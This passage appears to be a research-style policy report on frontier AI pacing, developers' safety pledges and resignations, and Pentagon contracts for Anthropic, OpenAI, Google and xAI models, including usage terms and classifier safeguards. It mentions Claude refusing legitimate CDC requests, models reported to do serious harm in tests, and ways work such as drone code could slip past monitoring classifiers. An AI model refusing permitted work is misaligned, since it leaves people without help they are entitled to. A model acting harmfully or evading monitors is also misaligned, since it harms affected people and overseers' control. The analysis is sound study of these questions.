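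Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research would have a larger effect if the company continued the practice. Lifland's group estimates that doing so would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In their calculation, researchers lose little by waiting because the previous AI model is only slightly worse.

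Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed as a legal minimum for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI will take six more generations of Claude to reach its most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with the driver offering to slow from 90 to 85 km/h.

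Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*.

Anthropic's willingness to stop altogether depends on Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses him of asserting this without arguing for it. The company hasn't published what test result or risk estimate would change its mind.

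### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original safety framework, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic removed the requirement on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the framework. Firstpost described the change as weakening one of the company's cornerstone safety pledges. Anthropic now promises safeguards and regular public reports on risk. It would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

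The main reason Anthropic gave was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, which is the problem that race models describe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw little sense in binding the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that it was difficult to measure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that governments were reluctant to regulate.

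Critics doubted that Anthropic was only responding to circumstances. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, said the race might not have escalated if developers had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to news, reported the same day, that the Pentagon was pressing the company to lift limits on military use. The timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Anthropic's staff also began using Mythos Preview that day.

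Later events offer some support to both sides. Anthropic paused some training in the summer and delayed more in November, so it was still willing to pause after dropping the promise. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and these pauses were fairly easy to make. Under the new rules, a developer that is slightly behind a rival can always conclude that the condition for delay doesn't apply.

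### Resignations, petitions and polls

Staff have influence because frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled people. The employees' petition, which now has 1,386 signatures according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), may have helped to lengthen the summer's training pauses or persuaded the companies to announce them. Some commentators credited it with causing the pauses, but the dates only partly support this. OpenAI restricted its research runs immediately after the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, five days before the petition came out.

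Several people resigned. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

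If enough people took Bengio's advice, a developer would find it harder to train new models and defend its reputation. But it would also lose the employees most likely to argue for a pause. At Anthropic, for example, the security team started the April effort that took engineers off product work. A developer can keep selling a finished model with far fewer researchers than it needs to build the next one, so departures hinder training more than deployment.

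People who worry about AI in general don't always call for a particular model to be withdrawn. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling the developer "not a safe AI company", partly because of the promise it had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's *AISN #86* (2026). The share sale still went ahead. Anthropic announced its training delay 12 days after the statement, but Amodei didn't present the delay as a response, and the company may well have decided on it earlier.

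AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought progress was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). OpenAI still had more demand that month than it could serve.

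Customers sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. Atlas Daily noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. But these people were rewarding Anthropic for refusing another customer, and they could keep using Claude themselves. The protests over GPT-4o are a better guide to how people might react to losing a model they like.

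### When a regulator can forbid the service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced a regulator that could take its cars off the road. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, the second such pause that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

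Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles also found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A company left to decide for itself could easily have argued that the benefits outweighed one bad episode, much as Anthropic argued when the government recalled Fable 5.

The regulator's order shifted the burden of proof to Waymo, which had to show that its cars could drive safely on California's freeways before they could return. The order also made it easier for Waymo to stop freeway driving in other states, since the company already had to fix the problem and would have looked reckless if it had continued there.

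Stopping was easier for Waymo than it would be for the developer of a general-purpose model. Waymo could remove freeways from its routes and still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A fault in a model's general behaviour can affect almost every use, so its developer may have no small part to switch off. The cars' mistakes were also visible to anyone, whereas Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to understand how Mythos 5 had behaved.

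### No leading model permanently withdrawn

No developer appears to have permanently withdrawn a leading model from its customers because it was dangerous. Companies did abandon some earlier systems that embarrassed them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse, and Meta removed the public demonstration of Galactica, a science model, after three days in 2022. Both were free experiments, so the companies gave up almost no revenue.

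Developers' responses were fairly predictable from how much money they would have lost by withdrawing each system. They discarded research prototypes and training runs, postponed products that nobody had yet bought, and added filters to models already on sale. The incentive argument predicts this pattern, but a developer that simply chose the mildest sufficient remedy would often act the same way, since withdrawing a model is unnecessary if good filters make it safe enough.

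The two explanations can be told apart only when the mild remedies fail. The closest case is Mythos 5, which partners use without filters. Anthropic chose to keep their access open while it worked on better precautions, which somewhat favours the incentive argument. However, the partners use the model to defend important software, so taking it away would have harmed safety as well as Anthropic's business.

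There are also too few cases to estimate how often a developer would withdraw a dangerous model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 are the clearest examples of models that did serious harm in tests and stayed in use. If developers withdrew such models half the time, two independent cases would both end without a withdrawal one time in four, so this result would not be surprising even if the incentive argument were wrong. It would take five cases in a row without a withdrawal to bring that chance below 5%.

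Even those two cases may not be proper tests, because neither developer concluded that its model was dangerous in the form it was selling. That judgement could be correct, or commercial pressure could have influenced it. METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents may help show which, since its staff can read the original records and interview employees.

The public record is incomplete. A developer may abandon a dangerous model before outsiders have heard of it, or keep using one after a bad test result without disclosing the result. Anthropic's February rollback became public only because the company chose to describe it six months later.

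## What governments and armed forces are buying

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War, first got a frontier model for secret work through intermediaries. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies together with Amazon's cloud service and Palantir, which makes data software for armies and spy agencies. Two years later, the Pentagon had dropped Claude and was using models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

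### Why a military wants a frontier model

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. According to Genbeta, former Pentagon officials and contractors described Claude as essential for getting through large amounts of information. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon has also said it wants AI for logistics, data collection and "campaigning", which means planning linked operations over a long period. A model that finds flaws in software can help a military repair its own systems or break into an enemy's. Much of the demand is for help with ordinary paperwork, such as the many forms and memos that an organisation of 3 million people produces.

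Officials also fear that an enemy will have a newer model than they do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because its developer might have fallen behind. He said that the leader changes every month, perhaps every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A customer who thinks this way will want each new model as soon as it exists, which puts pressure on a developer that would rather hold one back.

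A government can pay a developer, support it politically or threaten to exclude it. Elon Musk's xAI won its Pentagon award in July 2025, soon after President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. In February 2026, officials told Anthropic that it could lose its contract if it kept certain limits on military use. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. The designation would have excluded Anthropic as a supplier, while the law would have forced it to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms.

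### Four awards of up to $200 million

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon could spend less. The developers were to build "agentic AI workflows", meaning jobs that a model carries out over several steps.

Military staff could already use some commercial models without a direct contract. The Army had a workspace that ran on software from the company Ask Sage, and the Pentagon's data platforms had other models built in. One was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, where Claude later proved hardest to replace.

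The Pentagon said little about what the awards would pay for. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* provides much of that detail, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four developers agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes, for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

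The developers also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and where AI was heading, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also report on how adversaries used AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the developers test data and briefings on its missions, threats and future plans.

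A developer that tells the Pentagon what AI will soon be able to do, and then comments on its plans to buy AI, helps create military demand, so this arrangement makes it harder to treat that demand as a purely outside pressure. The developer may give honest advice, but it has an interest in what the Pentagon buys. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a similar objection to a clause under which developers would forecast the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. The clause does, however, give developers a formal opportunity to warn the Pentagon about a dangerous model.

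The papers also cover models made for military work. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One document described them as models that seldom refuse a request, but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft and the signed contract doesn't include this wording. A separate military version can complicate a withdrawal, because a developer that stops selling its public model still has to decide what to do about the military one.

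### The agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon ranks its computer networks by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Impact Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is for even more sensitive material.

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Under the new terms, OpenAI would send engineers to help military staff install and use the system, including at the commands that run operations. If those commands come to depend on the engineers, OpenAI could make the system harder to use by recalling them.

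On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its Level 6 and 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are established developers of leading models, although the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply cloud computing, Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Reflection is a young company that Nvidia backs.

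Officials didn't disclose what the May agreements were worth, when the systems would arrive or which models would come first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). The $200 million ceilings are therefore a poor guide to what the Pentagon now spends on AI.

### GenAI.mil

Most military staff use frontier models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok after clearing them for Level 5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon also planned to offer Claude there until its dispute with Anthropic.

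The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can chat with it, upload files and set up custom assistants, according to the Department of War. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* adds that the data stays inside the government's environment and that OpenAI won't use it to train its public models.

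| Product | Who supplies it | Network | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Maven (until 2026) | Anthropic, through Palantir | Classified | Intelligence analysis and targeting |
| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | OpenAI and xAI, through Palantir | Classified | The work Claude did before |
| Gemini for Government | Google | GenAI.mil, Level 5 | General office work |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | GenAI.mil, Level 5 | Paperwork and planning documents |
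| Grok, government version | xAI, part of SpaceX | GenAI.mil, Level 5 | General office work |

The website had a million users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff by the end of August, according to Fortune. But these figures count anyone who has ever used it. By 1 May, 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions" of prompts, which is somewhere between 15 and 70 per person on average in nearly five months, or at most a few a week.

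Reports of what the website can do also conflict. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. In September, an official with access told Vincent that they couldn't build agents there or use the models inside their email. The same official pays for Claude at home, and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. Access may vary between offices, or the Pentagon may count simple preset assistants as agents. Either way, many of these users could probably lose GenAI.mil without much disruption. The Pentagon depended more on the models in its classified work, where fewer people used them.

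### When the companies dropped their bans

Some of these sales would have broken the developers' own rules a few years earlier. After staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme the Maven system grew out of, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. It also promised that year not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025, five months before its Pentagon award. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" use until January 2024.

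Anthropic moved more gradually. In June 2024 it made an exception to its usage policy to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The partnership with Palantir followed five months later.

All three companies relaxed their rules before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in 2026, so fear of those threats can't explain why they entered the military market, though it may help explain why some of them later accepted the Pentagon's terms. The developers had more than one reason to enter. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presents its agreement as a matter of what the people who defend the country should have access to. Anthropic's Amodei has long argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. These beliefs also suit the companies' business, so it is hard to tell how much each motive matters.

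### Small contracts and large powers

OpenAI's award ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.25% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's $200 million award also ran for two years, it was worth at most 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue.

The awards were larger relative to revenue when the companies won them. $100 million a year was a little over 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2025. Commercial sales then grew so fast that the share became trivial.

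The Pentagon could become a much larger customer, though perhaps still a small source of revenue for the biggest developers. If it paid $20 a month for each of its 3 million staff, it would spend $720 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's current revenue or 2% of OpenAI's. Specialised military systems could cost more. WinBuzzer reports that defence leaders sought $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems in 2026, and even a tenth of that, about $3.4 billion, would be valuable to a developer. A developer might reasonably accept a small contract now for the chance of a large one later.

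The government's other powers can cost a developer far more. McNamee reports in Capital Brief that when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he said no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to impose this, but some defence technology companies stopped using Claude anyway. Losing just 1% of its revenue this way would cost Anthropic about $680 million a year, nearly seven times the most the Pentagon award could bring in.

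The recall of Fable 5 in June gives another comparison. If the government ordered Anthropic to stop selling a well-established leading model for 19 days, and Anthropic kept 80% of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $700 million, or three and a half times the award's ceiling.

These powers therefore explain the government's influence much better than its spending does, but they have limits. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after the Pentagon blacklisted it, though exclusion may have slowed that growth. The administration is also not always united. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting in September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A developer may take a threat from one department less seriously if another seems likely to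 relent.

### Seven months to stop using Claude

A developer gains some influence when a military depends on its model, because the military can't easily punish a supplier it needs. The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best available measure of that dependence. A senior defence official had predicted that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain" (Malwarebytes, 2026). On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products after the company insisted on limits to their use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in that campaign.

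| Date in 2026 | Progress of the move |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month limit |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief expects to need over a month just to begin |
| 1 May | Eight companies have agreements for classified networks |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing replacement models |
| Late August | The limit passes |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved |
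| 5 October | An official says that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The move took 220 days, more than a month longer than Hegseth had allowed. Nobody has publicly explained the delay. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said work had begun on installing a different model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Nearly three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

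A model on a classified network is hard to replace because it is part of a larger system. The Pentagon had to agree on terms with new suppliers, get their models onto the classified networks and test them on military work. Palantir's software also had to work with the new models. Users then had to learn how those models behaved, since ChatGPT and Claude can respond differently to the same instructions.

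Some parts of the military moved much sooner. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by 20 March a Marine Corps colonel was saying the corps wouldn't use Claude in Maven. Ruling out a tool before staff depend on it is presumably easier than replacing one in the middle of a war.

Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all the Palantir work had moved "months ago", and WinBuzzer reported in early May that Palantir had pulled Claude from the Pentagon's platforms. But Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the August deadline. It cites former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who said Claude was used for intelligence and for operations against Iran until late September. Michael had reason to make the move sound easy, because the government was fighting Anthropic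 in court. It may also be that most users had switched while a few kept using Claude. The safest date for the end of all use seems to be 5 October, because it comes after every report of continued use.

Adding a model can take almost as long as removing one. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, but staff didn't get it until 203 days later. Military approval and installation are slow in themselves. The dispute and secrecy can't explain the whole wait, because both sides wanted this deal and the website is unclassified.

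The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude by choice, while Claude was still running and alternatives were on the market. That figure doesn't show how long it could have coped if Claude had suddenly stopped. If Anthropic had found a grave danger in the model in March and cut off access within hours, as it did with Fable 5 in June, the Pentagon would have lost the model during a war, before it had approved a replacement for the same work. Its commanders would have had good reason to resist, even if they accepted that the danger was real.

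A second move of this kind should be quicker. Maven's users now have both ChatGPT and Grok, so the Pentagon could lose one and carry on with the other. Michael says that users like ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok much faster. Having two models also means that a developer that withdraws its own does less harm to military operations, which makes withdrawal easier to defend, but it achieves less because the military can give the same work to a rival's model. In the rule that formalises Katja Grace's argument, having several suppliers raises s, the chance that somebody else deploys a dangerous system anyway.

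The Pentagon now depends less on any one developer but more on frontier models in general. Using several developers doesn't protect it from a danger common to all the models.

### Purchases outside the United States

China's military can use American models without buying them from their developers. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. Meta prohibited military use but couldn't recall the weights. In July 2026, C4ISRNET reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Reuters also found Chinese military procurement notices in 2025 that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

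In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to models from the French developer Mistral AI, running on French infrastructure. France is accepting models less capable than the best American ones so that no foreign company or government can cut off its access.

Britain has relied more on American companies. In September 2025, its Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud. The contract is larger than any of the Pentagon's four awards, but it covers secure computing and data services as well as AI, so it doesn't show how much Britain is spending on models.

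Israel's military has bought access to AI through commercial cloud services. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that within six months of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the attack. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian and its partners reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

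## What the military contracts allow and who controls the model after sale

The Pentagon gave up Claude over a contract term, "any lawful use", that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had made standard seven weeks earlier. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he gave officials 180 days to add the term to every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the military must use models without usage-policy limits on lawful military work.

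The term lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier can't set further limits. Permitted uses include weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI only has to meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI. Illegal uses remain illegal, but in practice government lawyers decide what is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge them about a classified network.

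| | What it is | Who can change it | What happens if the military crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | A contract term that permits whatever the law permits | Lawmakers, courts and officials, by changing the law or its interpretation | The military breaks the law |
| Usage policy | A developer's rules for its customers | The developer, unless a contract fixes them | The military breaks the contract, if the contract includes the policy |
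| Red line | A use that a developer says it will never allow | The developer | Nothing, unless a contract or safeguard backs it up |
| Technical safeguard | A filter, or a refusal that the model learned in training | Whoever controls the model and its filters | The model doesn't do the work |

Only a technical safeguard can stop a use of the model without someone first noticing it, but safeguards can also block lawful work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, describes the incident.

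A filter is easier to remove than a trained refusal, because a filter is a separate program that its operator can switch off, while the refusal is part of the model's weights. This difference mattered when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a contract clause in March 2026. Under GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, an AI system "must not refuse" work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers wouldn't have had to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, so trained refusals might have survived. The law firm Jenner & Block reported that GSA dropped the rule in June, along with a licence for any lawful government purpose.

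### When a contract repeats the law

If a contract permits all lawful uses and then forbids illegal surveillance, the ban doesn't narrow the permitted uses, because the contract never permitted illegal surveillance.

A contract term that only requires the military to obey the law can still be useful. It makes breaking the law a breach of contract as well, which may give the supplier grounds to end the deal. It can also require the military to follow both the rules in force at signing and the current ones, so that the contract permits only uses allowed under both. For example, if Pentagon policy required a person to approve every strike when the contract was signed, and the Pentagon later dropped that rule, the contract would still forbid strikes without approval. Including the earlier rules matters most for rules like this one, which officials can change without asking Congress.

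A fixed date does not protect against a new interpretation of the same words. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, who wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo that said it complied with the rules.

### OpenAI's published terms

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's contract comes from *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company posted the day after it signed. OpenAI named three red lines. It would not let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

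The contract wording in the same post is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control, so the clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. On surveillance, the original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that qualifiers such as "unconstrained" leave the company's leaders room for manoeuvre.

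Altman also promised "human responsibility for the use of force". This is close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

OpenAI says that the contract applies the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, even if they later change. The published wording gives a date for only one of these rules, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence that cites it concerns testing, not human control. An unpublished clause may fix the others. Whether the contract keeps the older rules could soon matter, because President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

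OpenAI puts more trust in technical controls. The military can reach the models only through the cloud, so it can't run them on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and says it keeps full discretion over them. They include classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and can block what it does. OpenAI also sends the military engineers with security clearances, and cleared safety researchers are involved too. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that such controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. She is probably right, as long as the controls work on a classified network as OpenAI describes.

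On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional contract wording under which the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The two sides had not yet formally signed the wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. The law already lets the government buy a great deal of data about Americans. The surveillance clause is the strongest of the published terms because it forbids something that would otherwise be lawful.

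### Google's and xAI's terms

xAI agreed in February to let the military use Grok in classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Neither side has made public any further limits.

Google reached its agreement in late April. Under the reported terms, the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which relies on reporting by The Information. In contracts, "should not" usually expresses a wish, while "shall not", the phrase used in OpenAI's added wording, usually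 imposes a duty.

The two companies differ even more over safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of that decision. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, according to Fortune (2026). He described its limits as aspirational. Google defended the arrangement as API access to its commercial models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*.

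No full contract is public. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets and was asking people to trust it about the rest. Documents the outlet later obtained through its lawsuit include OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks, but the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence about those companies' current terms because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

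### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The lawsuit also produced the document about OpenAI models that seldom refuse, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 that contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates". It would matter a great deal if it were in force. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February agreeing to the contents of an expanded P00003. The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing on the released papers identifies them as drafts.

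A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer retracted the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. An official could easily have released the wrong draft, and the signatures of 6 February may belong to a different text with the same number. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has the same Mission Models heading, but the government blacked out everything under it. Until the Pentagon releases the promised document, outsiders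 cannot tell which account is correct.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some point asked for models that rarely refuse. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only the last round of negotiations.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a military analyst has legally bought the phone-location records of a million Americans and asks a model to look for patterns. The case is realistic, since the digital-rights group EFF notes that the Defense Department acquires vast amounts of personal information from companies. A plain "any lawful use" term permits this analysis. Google's terms discourage mass surveillance, but their wording on human oversight might apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, a supervised analyst could go ahead.

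OpenAI's terms forbid the analysis if its purpose is to track Americans. But if the analyst is looking for a foreign agent and the model profiles thousands of Americans while searching, the Pentagon could say it hadn't tracked them deliberately. Anthropic had similarly warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Suppose a model recommends 60 targets and an officer approves them all in five minutes, or five seconds each. OpenAI's published terms probably allow this, because a person made the decision and the terms set no minimum time for it. Glover observes that Altman's "human responsibility" might mean only that someone is accountable afterwards. In this case, the officer would be. Google's terms at least mention target selection, and five seconds is hardly appropriate oversight, but Google can't veto the strike. Technical safeguards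 would also be of limited use, because a classifier could detect a request for targets but couldn't detect how carefully the officer read the answer.

A cloud model could also write software for an armed drone. OpenAI argues that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require a model on an edge device, which its contract rules out. That restriction stops OpenAI's model from flying a drone without a connection, but the model could still write an ordinary program for the military to install on the drone. The program would then run without OpenAI's cloud or safeguards. The ban on independently directing weapons may not apply either, because the program, not OpenAI's system, would be directing the drone. OpenAI's classifiers might block a request for targeting code, but code for steering around a tree looks much the same whether or not the drone is armed. A source whom Glover cites says that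 much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, takes place in the cloud anyway.

Developers have been cautious about their own work on drones, but they can decline to build a weapon and still supply a model that helps someone else build it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI's role in a bid for a Pentagon drone contest was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Google left a $100 million contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, but then signed the agreement that gives the military broad use of its models.

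OpenAI's published terms let it update its classifiers and don't mention asking the Pentagon first. If OpenAI tightened a classifier while a command was using its model to plan a rescue, the model could start refusing requests it had answered an hour earlier. Even a well-meant change could endanger lives. In his June memorandum, Trump directed officials to make sure no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon applies this to classifiers, OpenAI will lose some of the discretion it advertised in February.

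### What the developer can do after delivery

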